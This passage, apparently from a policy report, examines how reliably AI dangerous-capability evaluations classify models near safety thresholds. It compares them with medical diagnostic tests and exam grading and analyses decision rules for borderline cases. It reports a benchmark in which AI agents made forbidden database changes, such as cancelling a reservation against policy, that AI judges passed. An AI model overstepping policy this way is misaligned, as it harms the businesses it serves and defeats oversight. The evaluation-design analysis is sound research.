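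The reviewers also worried that the verdict depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom commented on chemical weapons. A different group of experts might have disagreed, and nobody can estimate how often that would happen without asking other groups. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning but adds very little as a check on its measurements.

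### One run, two ways of marking it

Two organisations can give a model the same tasks, see the same behaviour and still reach different verdicts because they mark the results differently. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. Im ran 2,160 episodes and recorded every change the agents made to the company's database.

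The benchmark's native scoring compares the final state of the database with a reference answer. Companies that use such agents in practice usually have no reference answer, so they rely on an AI judge that reads the transcript. Im applied both methods to every episode:

| Comparison | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| The AI judge with itself, on a second reading | 98.2% |
| The AI judge with native scoring | 56.2% |

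If each method passed half the episodes, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 56.2% agreement may be little better than chance. The judge's inconsistency explains almost none of the disagreement. It changed its verdict on only 1.8% of episodes, so perfect consistency could have raised its agreement with native scoring by at most about 2 percentage points. The methods disagree mainly because the judge reads the conversation, while native scoring checks what happened to the data.

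In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancelled it even though the airline's policy did not allow anyone to do so. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it, but the episode failed native scoring because the reservation was gone.

Two people independently labelled 120 episodes to find out which method was right more often. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when Im gave it the policy or the full transcript. A judge based on a stronger model still passed six. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

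A simple rule also caught all 11. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. It works only if someone has specified in advance which tasks call for a change. Some hazard tests also have a correct answer specified in advance, such as the hidden text that a model must retrieve in a hacking puzzle. Testers have no such answer for a written plan to make a pathogen, so they have to rely on the kind of judgement that failed here.

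The choice of tasks affected the results as much as the marking did. Without extra safeguards, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. If the limit had been 5%, they would have failed an airline suite but passed a retail one.

Tau2-bench is not a hazard test, and 11 forbidden changes are a small sample. Native scoring can also be wrong. Im cites a study in which 8 to 17% of the changes that agents made in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final database was correct. But developers also use AI models to mark dangerous capability tests, and Im's results show that a developer that checked this judge only by running it twice would have wrongly thought it excellent.

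### Tests that governments could run together

None of these cases compares two developers' own test suites for the same hazard on the same models, so they can't show how often OpenAI's verdicts would differ from Anthropic's or Google's, or which company's threshold is the strictest. The comparison of BioLP-Bench with ProtocolQA comes closest, but no developer chose those thresholds for its own policy.

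Government institutes are well placed to do better because they don't sell the models they test. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institutes' international network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. Shared guidance may make the institutes' methods more similar, but it does not provide two verdicts on the same model to compare.

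In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, the UK and Canada went a little further and agreed to explore coordinated evaluations. The two institutes might divide the work, with one testing biology and the other cyberattacks. That would save effort, but it would produce no evidence of whether their verdicts agree unless both also tested some of the same models for the same hazard.

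They would also need access to the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get access to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not permanently lose access to OpenAI's models. But as long as access is voluntary, a company can withhold the model whose verdict is most in doubt.

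## What medicine and school examinations found when different tests fed one decision

Hospitals and exam boards often use several tests to make one decision, and researchers have measured how often those tests disagree about real patients and pupils. Lung cancer, diabetes and English school examinations each had a different main cause of disagreement and a different remedy.

### Four tumour tests for one kind of drug

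Some tumours carry a protein called PD-L1, which holds back the immune system's attack. Several drugs block PD-L1 and tend to work better when a tumour has more of it. To measure PD-L1, a laboratory stains a thin slice of the tumour and a pathologist estimates the percentage of cells that took up the stain.

Each drug maker developed its drug together with its own staining test and cut-off. These are the four combinations that researchers first compared in lung cancer:

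| Test | Drug | Cut-off in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 22C3 | Pembrolizumab | 1% of tumour cells |
| 28-8 | Nivolumab | 1% of tumour cells |
| SP263 | Durvalumab | 25% of tumour cells |
| SP142 | Atezolizumab | 1% of tumour cells, or immune cells over 1% of the tumour's area |

Few hospitals could run all four tests. Tsao, Kerr and colleagues (2017) explain in *IASLC Atlas of PD-L1 Immunohistochemistry Testing in Lung Cancer* that the tests need different staining machines and that most laboratories own only one kind. So hospitals wanted to know whether one test could be used for every drug.

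Four competing drug companies, two test makers and an international lung cancer association set up the Blueprint project to compare PD-L1 tests for lung cancer. Hirsch, McElhinny and colleagues (2017), in *PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assays for lung cancer*, stained 39 tumours with all four tests and compared the results for 38 of them. Nineteen tumours were above every test's cut-off and five were below every one. The other 14, or 37%, would have received different verdicts depending on the test.

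That figure counts a tumour as split if even one of the four tests differs from the rest, so any two tests agreed more often than it suggests. With only 38 tumours, it is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 53%. The researchers chose tumours to cover the full range of PD-L1 levels, so the rate among ordinary patients could be quite different.

The project also checked whether one test could stand in for another. Pathologists' readings of each stain went through another drug's scoring rule, and the researchers compared the result with the verdict of that drug's own test:

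| Scoring rule from | 22C3 stain | 28-8 stain | SP263 stain | SP142 stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22C3 | – | 94.7% | 89.5% | 63.2% |
| 28-8 | 94.7% | – | 89.5% | 63.2% |
| SP263 | 89.5% | 86.8% | – | 65.8% |
| SP142 | 86.8% | 81.6% | 86.8% | – |

The 22C3 and 28-8 tests, which share a cut-off of 1%, gave different results for two tumours, one in each direction, which looks like chance. The SP142 stain consistently marked fewer tumour cells, so using it with the 1% cut-off changed the result for 14 of the 38 tumours. A weaker stain has the same effect as a higher cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would normally compensate, but there is hardly any room below 1%.

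Mismatched cut-offs therefore seem to explain most of the disagreement between the lung cancer tests. Three of the four tests measured nearly the same thing, but one of those three had a cut-off 25 times as high as the other two. The fourth test gave lower readings than the others.

How a laboratory runs a test can matter as much as which test it uses. Tsao and colleagues show slices of one lung tumour stained with the same antibody but prepared differently. In some slices, 20% of the tumour cells were positive, and in others 90%. The cut-off for pembrolizumab as a first treatment is 50%, so the preparation alone would have decided which side of it the tumour fell on. Elicitation affects an AI model's score in much the same way.

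### What doctors did about it

In 2017 Hirsch advised doctors to keep using the test paired with each drug, because nobody had shown that patients chosen with a different test did equally well. SP263 had already become available as a test for nivolumab on the basis of comparison studies, although no clinical data supported that pairing.

In the second phase of Blueprint, Tsao, Kerr and colleagues (2018) compared five tests on specimens from ordinary practice, in *PD-L1 Immunohistochemistry Comparability Study in Real-Life Clinical Samples*. According to The ASCO Post's *Unraveling PD-L1 Assays in NSCLC*, three of the tests were interchangeable as long as the pathologist used the drug's own scoring rule. Doctors thus kept each drug's cut-off and changed only the stain. This required the three stains to give similar percentages around the cut-offs, but it did not require a common scale of PD-L1.

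Even those three tests are not always interchangeable. A meta-analysis, *"Interchangeability" of PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assays*, found 28-8 and SP263 acceptable in place of 22C3 at a cut-off of 50%. At 1%, both gave false positives for more than a tenth of the tumours that were below the cut-off on 22C3. In a British quality scheme, *External quality assessment demonstrates that PD-L1 22C3 and SP263 assays are systematically different*, 22C3 gave clearly higher readings than SP263 on two samples that the organisers had chosen because they were near a cut-off. The two tests gave similar readings on the other six samples, so the difference would not have shown up without those two.

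### The same tests in other cancers

Agreement in lung cancer did not carry over to other tumours. *Comparison of SP142 and 22C3 PD-L1 assays in a population-based cohort* reports verdicts on 232 breast tumours, with each test at its usual cut-off for that disease:

| | 22C3: above | 22C3: below |
|---|---|---|
| SP142: above | 60 | 58 |
| SP142: below | 3 | 111 |

The SP142 and 22C3 tests agreed on 74% of the tumours, with a kappa of 0.48. In 58 of the 61 disagreements, SP142 put the tumour above its cut-off and 22C3 put it below, which is the pattern expected when one cut-off is stricter than the other. The obvious fix is to lower the 22C3 cut-off from a score of 10 to 1. That raises the share of tumours 22C3 puts above its cut-off from 27% to 54%, close to the 51% for SP142.

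But two tests can put the same share of tumours above a threshold without picking the same tumours. In *Choice of PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assay influences clinical eligibility for gastric cancer immunotherapy*, the 22C3 and SP142 tests each put 170 of 344 stomach tumours above a score of 1. They agreed on only 65% of the tumours, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 60 tumours were above the threshold on 22C3 alone, and about 60 on SP142 alone.

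With the threshold at a score of 10, agreement between the 22C3 and SP142 tests rose to 90%, mainly because few tumours reached that score on either test. The published totals imply that only 11 of the 24 tumours that reached it on 22C3 also reached it on SP142.

The 22C3 and 28-8 tests had agreed on 95% of lung tumours, but they agreed on only 62% of stomach tumours at a score of 1. One likely reason is that the stomach score counts immune cells as well as tumour cells, and Blueprint had found immune cells much harder to measure consistently. Two AI developers' test suites could likewise agree about cyberattacks but disagree about biological weapons.

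### Three tests for diabetes

In diabetes, too much sugar stays in the blood. A fasting glucose test measures blood sugar after a night without food, and a result of 7.0 millimoles per litre or more counts as diabetes. A glucose tolerance test measures it two hours after a sugary drink, with a cut-off of 11.1. The HbA1c test measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in red blood cells, which reflects the average level over the past two or three months. Its cut-off is 6.5%.

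*Effects of diabetes definition on global surveillance of diabetes prevalence and diagnosis* (NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, 2015) pooled 96 surveys with 331,288 participants. Among people without an earlier diagnosis, HbA1c identified only 52.8% of those who had diabetes by the fasting test and 30.5% of those who had it by either the fasting test or the tolerance test. Only 0.26% of the people below the fasting cut-off were above the HbA1c cut-off.

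The raw agreement rate would almost completely hide the cases HbA1c misses. If 3% of the people tested have undiagnosed diabetes by the fasting test, the two tests give the same result for about 98% of people, even though HbA1c misses nearly half of the cases.

Lowering the HbA1c cut-off from 6.5% to 6.1% would help, but the test would still find only 72.8% of the people whom the fasting test finds. When the collaboration compared groups of the same age and sex within each survey, HbA1c gave a lower rate of diabetes than fasting glucose in 43% of the groups and a higher rate in 42%. If misaligned cut-offs were the only cause of the disagreement, most groups would have differed in the same direction. The main cause seems to be that the tests measure different aspects of how the body handles sugar.

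Smaller studies show how much the gap depends on the people tested. *Shifting from glucose diagnosis to the new HbA1c diagnosis reduces the capability of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score* covers 1,712 people who took all three tests. HbA1c classified 3.6% of them as diabetic, fasting glucose 3.1%, and the World Health Organization's criteria, which include the tolerance test, 9.2%. Among 7,412 American adults, Tucker (2020), in *Limited Agreement between Classifications of Diabetes and Prediabetes*, found that HbA1c confirmed only 34% of the diabetes diagnoses from the tolerance test, and fasting glucose only 44%. In *The prevalence of diabetes amongst young Emirati female adults*, however, HbA1c identified 48 women and fasting glucose only three, all among the 48.

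### Why medicine accepts all three

The World Health Organization and the American Diabetes Association both accept HbA1c for diagnosis despite these differences. The test is convenient because patients don't have to fast. If everyone takes a test that catches 53% of cases, it finds more people with diabetes than a perfect test that only half of them take.

An HbA1c result above the line is also fairly safe to act on. In the example with 3% undiagnosed diabetes, the fasting test would confirm about 86% of those results. A result below the line is less trustworthy, but doctors can repeat the test or order another, and diabetes usually develops slowly enough for that to be useful.

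There is also no single correct test to judge the others against. Doctors want to prevent the damage that diabetes does later, so the best test is the one that best predicts this damage. The collaboration considers it an open question whether HbA1c is that test.

Medicine has stricter rules for comparing countries or following a trend. Governments have set a target of halting the rise in diabetes, and a country could appear to meet or miss it just by switching tests. The collaboration therefore recommends fasting glucose for all population surveys. A survey that uses HbA1c should also measure fasting glucose in some participants, to show how the two relate.

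The collaboration also derived equations to convert a population's diabetes rate under the fasting test into its rate under the fasting and tolerance tests combined. The two rates have a correlation of 0.98 across groups, but the equations can't be used to identify which individuals' diagnoses would change. So doctors diagnose patients without a common scale, but they need a common test or a conversion to track an epidemic. This supports the distinction between verdicts and forecasts in the argument about AI thresholds, though the verdicts in diabetes match much less well than that argument would require.

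### Examination grades in England

Pupils in England take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Several exam boards set their own papers and grade boundaries for the same qualifications. Colleges and employers turn the results into yes-or-no decisions when they ask for a particular grade. Tes, a magazine for teachers, gives the example of a college place that depends on whether a pupil gets a 3 or a 4 in GCSE English.

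Ofqual, the examinations regulator, has estimated how often marking alone changes a grade. Exam boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's work, typically about one answer in 20, without telling the examiner which they are. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million comparisons between an examiner's mark and the senior examiners' mark from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them on answers mixed in this way. They call the senior examiners' mark "definitive", and the definitive grade is the one it leads to.

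For whole qualifications, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. The averages for single papers show the pattern across subjects:

| Subject | Average probability of the definitive grade, single papers |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 0.86 |
| Biology | 0.79 |
| French | 0.74 |
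| Psychology | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.60 |
| Economics | 0.58 |
| English literature | 0.51 |
| History | 0.51 |
| English language and literature | 0.45 |

These figures measure only disagreement between people marking the same answers, so they don't show how a pupil would have done on different questions or with a different exam board. Im's comparison of two ways to mark the same AI agents also measured only disagreement in marking.

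The probability that a script gets the right grade falls sharply near a grade boundary, as the probability of a correct classification does near the cut score of an AI suite. If marking errors on a paper follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 marks, a script 2 marks above the boundary between grades 3 and 4 has a 25% chance of getting a 3. At 5 marks above, the chance is 5%, and at 10 marks it is less than 0.1%. In the mathematics GCSE that Rhead and colleagues use as an example, only scripts within a few marks of a boundary had much risk of getting the wrong grade.

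Consistency also depends on how far apart the grade boundaries are. If pupils' marks were spread evenly and each grade were 10 marks wide, these errors would leave about 76% of pupils with the definitive grade. If each grade were 6 marks wide, the same marking would leave 61% with it. An exam paper that doesn't spread pupils out has narrower grades, so it will look less consistent even if the examiners are just as careful.

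Whole qualifications are graded more reliably than single papers because marking errors partly cancel, as they do when a test suite has more tasks. This requires errors on different questions to be independent, which is plausible in England because boards usually send a pupil's answers to several examiners. A test suite marked entirely by one AI judge lacks that safeguard.

### Different examiners or wrong grades?

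The main cause here was judgement about long written answers. Two competent examiners can give the same essay different marks, whereas mathematics questions usually have one right answer. Consistent harshness or leniency was a smaller problem, at least in physics, where average marks were typically within 2% of the definitive marks. But on one paper, examiners marked one optional question 2.5 marks too harshly on average and the alternative 1.2 marks too generously, so a pupil's choice of question affected the result.

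Critics have emphasized these numbers. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* calculates that only about 20 in 100 pupils who take A levels in English language, English literature and history receive three correct grades. For mathematics, further mathematics and physics, it is about 81 in 100.

An essay may deserve more than one mark, but the boards record only one as definitive, so "wrong" is too strong a word for some of these grades. Rhead and colleagues also found that more than 95% of candidates in every qualification would get the definitive grade or the one next to it. A one-grade difference still matters to a pupil who needs a 4 and gets a 3. But most changes of grade don't cross the one boundary a college cares about, so the figure of 0.52 greatly overstates how often the college's decision would change.

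Boards use the pre-marked answers to catch unreliable examiners, whom they can retrain or stop from marking. Rhead and colleagues tried several ways to flag papers with unusually inconsistent marking, and the share flagged ranged from 3% to 27%. They rejected a single standard for all subjects because it would have pushed English and history exams toward replacing essays with short questions, which are easier to mark but test something else. Developers of AI tests face a similar temptation to use multiple-choice questions about biology, because these give more repeatable scores than a written plan or a laboratory trial.

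Pupils can also ask for a review. They or their schools challenged 4.6% of grades in 2025, down from 5.1% the year before, according to Tes.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The diabetes surveys included enough people with the disease to reveal a serious weakness in HbA1c. A panel of 20 AI models might include only four that are truly dangerous. If a test suite caught two of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Blueprint's sample of 38 tumours is closer in size to what AI evaluators could test, but the tumours came from unrelated patients, while many AI models are successive versions of one another.

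Tumours will also look much the same next year, so a comparison of staining tests stays useful for a long time, whereas AI models will probably be stronger by then and may do the same tasks in new ways. The stomach results show that agreement on one kind of tumour can carry over badly to another, even when the tests stay the same.

Two AI evaluators can test identical copies of a model, provided the developer gives them the same version. This is an advantage over PD-L1 testing, where two slices of the same tumour may really differ because PD-L1 can vary a great deal within it.

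Medicine can also check its tests against what happens to patients. In *Efficacy of Atezolizumab in Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Gadgeel, Hirsch and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in which patients lived longer on atezolizumab than on chemotherapy, whether doctors measured PD-L1 with the SP142 or the 22C3 test. Only survival data could show that the two tests predicted the drug's benefit about equally well, although they often disagree about individual tumours.

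No one can wait for an attack to check a judgement about whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons, and if the safeguards work, no attack will happen. Trials with novices provide some of the missing evidence, but they are slow and can only test harmless substitutes. In this respect, AI testing is closer to school examinations than to medicine. No later event proves that an essay deserved a 4, so examiners rely on the judgement of senior colleagues, much as AI developers rely on experts.

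The incentives also differ. Drug companies had a stake in the result, because a lower cut-off lets them sell to more patients, and their own pathologists read the slides in Blueprint's first phase. But they had to show in trials that patients above the cut-off benefited. An AI developer builds the model, usually chooses the suite and the cut score, and has to pay for the safeguards if the model is placed above the threshold. Two developers can both save money if their suites miss the same danger, so a regulator has more reason to ask for outside evidence when both suites place a model below the threshold than a doctor has when two tumour tests give the same result.

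## Rules for deciding borderline cases

When a model is close to a threshold, its developer has to decide on safeguards before anyone can be sure which side the model is on. The developer can adopt a rule in advance for making that decision. A few such rules make two test suites more likely to put a model on the same side, but most only change which models the suites classify differently.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

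Suppose a model has probability *P* of being above the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards and the model is really below, the result is a false alarm. If the developer leaves them out and the model is really above, the result is a miss. On average,

cost of adding safeguards = (1 − *P*) × cost of a false alarm

cost of leaving them out = *P* × cost of a miss

Adding safeguards is therefore the cheaper choice when

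*P* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Doctors use the same rule. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

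The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh a miss against a false alarm. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer is 20% or more considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. By the same reasoning, a company that adds safeguards only when it is at least 90% sure a model is dangerous treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss.

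The harm from a miss depends on how well the safeguards work, because leaving out safeguards that would have failed does little extra harm. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, the drug is worth taking for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, it is worth taking at a risk of 5% or more. Likewise, when safeguards work better, a developer is justified in applying them on weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

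The hardest part is estimating the harm from a miss, which means releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. If a miss were a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about 0.1%, and nearly every frontier model would need them. The estimate should be of expected harm, which takes into account the chance that nobody misuses the model. Expected harm is much smaller than the harm from a successful attack, and very uncertain.

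Developers can also disagree about *P* after seeing the same score. Suppose the cut score is 60%, a model scores 55%, and the standard error is 7 points. A developer who knew nothing about the model beforehand would put the probability that it is above the cut at about 24%. Based on earlier models, another developer might have expected a score of about 45%, give or take 7 points. Combining that expectation with the result gives a probability of about 2%. Under a 10% rule, the first developer adds safeguards and the second does not. A regulator who wants them to act alike has to fix the starting assumption as well as the ratio of costs.

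### Guard bands

Factories have a similar problem when they check products against a limit. An international guide to such decisions, from a joint committee of measurement organisations (JCGM, 2012), begins with a rule called simple acceptance. Like a plain cut score, this rule compares the measured value with the limit and ignores measurement error.

A guard band is a margin between a limit and the value at which someone acts. For an AI model, it means adding safeguards at a score below the cut. The band's width depends on the probability at which the developer decides to act. To act when there is a 10% chance that the model's true score is above the cut, the developer needs a band of 1.28 standard errors, assuming it knew little about the model beforehand. With 50 independent tasks and a cut of 60%, the band is about 9 points wide, so the developer adds safeguards at a score of 51%.

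The band can also go on the other side of the limit. JCGM uses the example of a police radar with a 2% error on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only when the radar shows 107 km/h or more. This protects innocent drivers but lets some guilty ones go.

Conversely, a rule that guards against accepting faulty items can reject good ones. In another of the guide's examples, a factory makes 100 resistors, ten of them faulty, and inspects them using a guard band just inside the permitted range. Only one faulty resistor passes, but the factory also throws away seven good ones, which make up 44% of the 16 it rejects.

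A guard band doesn't make two suites agree more often. It moves the point at which they disagree. The next table shows two suites with a standard error of 7 points:

| True score | Disagreement if safeguards start at 60% | Disagreement if safeguards start at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1% | 18% |
| 51% | 18% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 18% |
| 69% | 18% | 1% |

The second column of percentages is the first moved down by 9 points. On each suite, the band reduces the chance that a model exactly at the threshold goes without safeguards from 50% to 10%. The disagreements now concern models that are probably safe, where a mistake does less harm.

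Guard bands can create disagreement if each developer matches the band to its own suite. A suite with 200 tasks needs a band of only about 4 points, so safeguards would start at about 56%, compared with 51% for the shorter suite. The two developers would then treat a model with a true score of 53% on both suites differently about 56% of the time, compared with 17% if both acted at 60%. This is not necessarily a reason to avoid guard bands. The developer with the shorter suite accepts more false alarms because it knows less about the model's true score, and it can reduce them by writing more tasks.

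### Early warnings

Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines come from *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes only basic testing for models below the line and more rigorous assurance for those above it.

A false alarm that leads only to more testing is much less of a burden than one that leads to full safeguards, so the cost rule allows a low warning level. On a suite with a cut of 60% and a standard error of 7 points, a model exactly at the threshold would set off a warning level of 46% about 98% of the time. The low level matters because a model that doesn't set off the warning may never be given the better test.

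Food inspectors use a guard band when they test for nandrolone, a steroid that occurs naturally in some animals but that farmers may not use to promote growth. In JCGM's example, the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but a laboratory whose screening test has a small known error treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more, then follows up with a confirmation procedure. Because this guard band is above the limit, some borderline samples pass the screening test. For dangerous capabilities, it would be safer to put the band below the limit.

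A warning level by itself only adds another cutoff on which test suites can disagree. It helps them agree about safeguards if the follow-up testing is more accurate than the screening, not just longer.

The right distance between the warning and the threshold also depends on how fast models improve. Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if models seem to be improving too fast for its current safety buffer.

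### "Undecided" and what happens next

A developer could also decline to choose a side when the interval around a score crosses the threshold, as Epstein did with the clinical benchmark. JCGM labels such a case "conformity cannot be decided", at least without more information about the shape of the uncertainty.

Suppose two developers each run a test suite and call a model "above" the threshold if it scores 69% or more, "below" if it scores under 51%, and "undecided" in between. If the model's true score is 60%, each suite has an 80% chance of giving "undecided" and a 10% chance of giving each other verdict. The two suites give opposite verdicts, one "above" and one "below", only 2% of the time, compared with 50% if there were a single cutoff at 60% and no "undecided" option.

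Safeguards must still be on or off while a model is undecided, so this improvement is smaller than it looks. The real border is at 51% if undecided models get safeguards, as with the guard band, and at 69% if they don't. If two developers chose different defaults, they would treat this model differently 82% of the time, even with identical test suites and thresholds. Agreeing on whether undecided models get safeguards can therefore matter more than improving the tests.

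According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as meeting its High level for biological weapons as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model did. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.

Retesting with fresh tasks raises agreement. If a model's true score is 65% and the threshold is 60%, two 50-task suites disagree about it 36% of the time. If each developer adds another 150 tasks when the first result is between 51% and 69%, and then uses the combined score, disagreement falls to about 16%. Giving every model all 200 tasks would reduce it only slightly more, to about 14%. A model with a true score of 40% would need the extra tasks only about 6% of the time, so the rule saves effort on models far from the threshold.

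A model whose true ability is exactly at the threshold is equally likely to score above or below it, however many tasks it attempts. More testing therefore can't settle its classification, and someone has to choose a default.

### One success on a cyber range

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks should trigger stronger safeguards. Testers would run the model on The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which several recent models have completed a full attack. They would fix the number of attempts in advance, allow 100 million tokens for each, and always use the same software. The stronger safeguards would apply when the lower confidence bound on the model's completion rate was above zero.

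The bound is supposed to stop the verdict from turning on a single lucky attempt. It can't do that. The Clopper-Pearson method, which they specify, finds the lowest true rate at which a result at least this good would still occur 2.5% of the time. For one success in *n* attempts,

lower bound = 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

With one success in ten attempts, the lower confidence bound is about 0.25%. A single success puts the bound above zero for any number of attempts, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. The trigger is therefore met whenever the model succeeds at least once, and the confidence bound adds nothing.

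If a model's true completion rate is *q*, the chance that the trigger fires is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For two evaluators who use the same number of attempts:

| True completion rate | Fires, 10 attempts | Evaluators disagree, 10 attempts | Fires, 50 attempts | Evaluators disagree, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 17% | 39% | 48% |
| 5% | 40% | 48% | 92% | 14% |
| 10% | 65% | 45% | 99% | 1% |
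| 20% | 89% | 19% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

For a model that completes one attack in ten, the evaluators disagree 45% of the time when each makes ten attempts. More attempts make the verdict more repeatable for this model, but they also make the trigger stricter. With ten attempts, the trigger has an even chance of firing for a model whose true success rate is 6.7%. With 50 attempts, that rate falls to 1.4%. The number of attempts is effectively part of the threshold, so Anterola and colleagues are right to insist on fixing it beforehand. In the published results they list, Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 had ten.

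They also put the success rates of both those models below 5%, because neither completed the attack. Ten failures don't justify that estimate, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

The trigger still has advantages. No model released before 2026 had completed the full attack, so a first success marks a change in what models can do. With a yes-or-no rule, regulators also would not have to argue about why the limit should be 5% and not 8%. The rule would also have removed a large inconsistency by requiring stronger safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI added safeguards after classifying GPT-5.5 as High, but Mythos Preview, which completed the attack more often, triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because that policy has no cyber threshold.

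A regulator who wanted protection from lucky successes could require the lower bound to exceed 5%, which takes three successes in ten attempts. The rule would then have an even chance of flagging a model whose true success rate is about 26%, and two evaluators testing that model would disagree about half the time. Raising the border this way also means more misses.

The opposite approach is to require proof that the model is below the threshold. A regulator might add safeguards unless a developer can show, with 95% confidence, that the completion rate is under 10%. Ten attempts would not be enough, even if all of them failed. The developer would need 29 failures in a row, since 0.9 to the 29th power is just under 5%. A model with a true rate of 10% would get safeguards about 95% of the time, and two evaluators would disagree about it 9% of the time. They would disagree much more often about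 a model with a true rate of 2 or 3%.

With exactly 29 attempts, the rules "at least one success" and "prove it is below 10%" give the same verdict on every model. Under the first rule, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards benefits from making as few attempts as possible. Under the second, too few attempts leave the safeguards in place, and making more can help the developer clear the model. With 46 attempts, it could do so despite one success.

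Demanding proof that a model is below the threshold takes more testing and produces more false alarms than demanding proof that it is above. But it is the right rule if failing to flag a model above the threshold is much worse than a false alarm.

### When two suites test the same model

If a regulator has results from two suites, it can add safeguards when either puts the model above the threshold, or only when both do. Suppose each suite misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. For 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, the expected results are:

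| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suite alone | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| Either suite triggers | 0.8 | 15.2 | 22.4 |
| Both must trigger | 7.2 | 0.8 | 65.6 |

"Either" is by far the best rule here. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the order would reverse, and "both" would be best with a total penalty of 8, followed by one suite with 12 and "either" with 16.

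The two rules differ only on models where the suites split. There are about 21 such models, of which about 6 (31%) are dangerous. That is well above 10%, so the cost rule supports safeguards. If only five of the 100 models were dangerous, about 9% of the split models would be dangerous, and the cost rule would narrowly favour "both".

Doctors often use the "both must trigger" rule. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with a suspicious blood test, ten of whom have dangerous cancer. Doctors could biopsy all of them, or give a second test and biopsy only the men it flags. The second test catches four of the ten cancers and wrongly flags nine of the other 90 men, so using it would cut biopsies from 100 to 13 but miss six cancers. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the second test is worthwhile, because the total harm is equivalent to 63 unnecessary biopsies instead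 of 90. If a missed cancer is more than 13.5 times as bad, it is better to biopsy everyone.

The "either" rule also flags more safe models with each suite added. Five independent suites that each flag 10% of safe models would together flag 41% of them. The rule prevents fewer misses than the table suggests if the suites tend to miss the same dangerous models.

Combining verdicts ends the conflict between two particular suites, because every developer that uses the same pair of results must reach the same decision. But the decision can still change if the suites are run again. If a model has a 29% chance of scoring above the cut on each suite, a rule that triggers when either score is above the cut has about an even chance of triggering, so a fresh pair of runs would give a different decision about half the time.

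### Who chooses the suite

All these rules assume that the developer reports whatever it finds. Suppose it can instead run three suites on a dangerous model and rely on the result it prefers. If each suite independently has an 80% chance of putting the model above the threshold, all three will do so only 51% of the time. In the other 49% of cases, the developer can report a result below the threshold. Free choice among three suites therefore has the same effect as requiring all three to trigger, which is the most lenient way of combining them.

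Even an honest developer may find reasons to distrust the suite that put its model above the threshold. Repeating one suite until it gives a "below" result would be just as effective at clearing the model, so a retesting rule has to specify beforehand when testing stops.

Moving the cut score is even easier. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB-53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies. A developer could therefore write a lenient cut score into its framework, follow it and face no penalty under that provision.

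High agreement between competitors' test suites would not reveal whether they had all chosen lenient cutoffs. Someone outside the developer needs to check whether the suite can detect dangerous models, whether the developer set the cutoff before seeing the results, and whether it ran other suites without reporting them.

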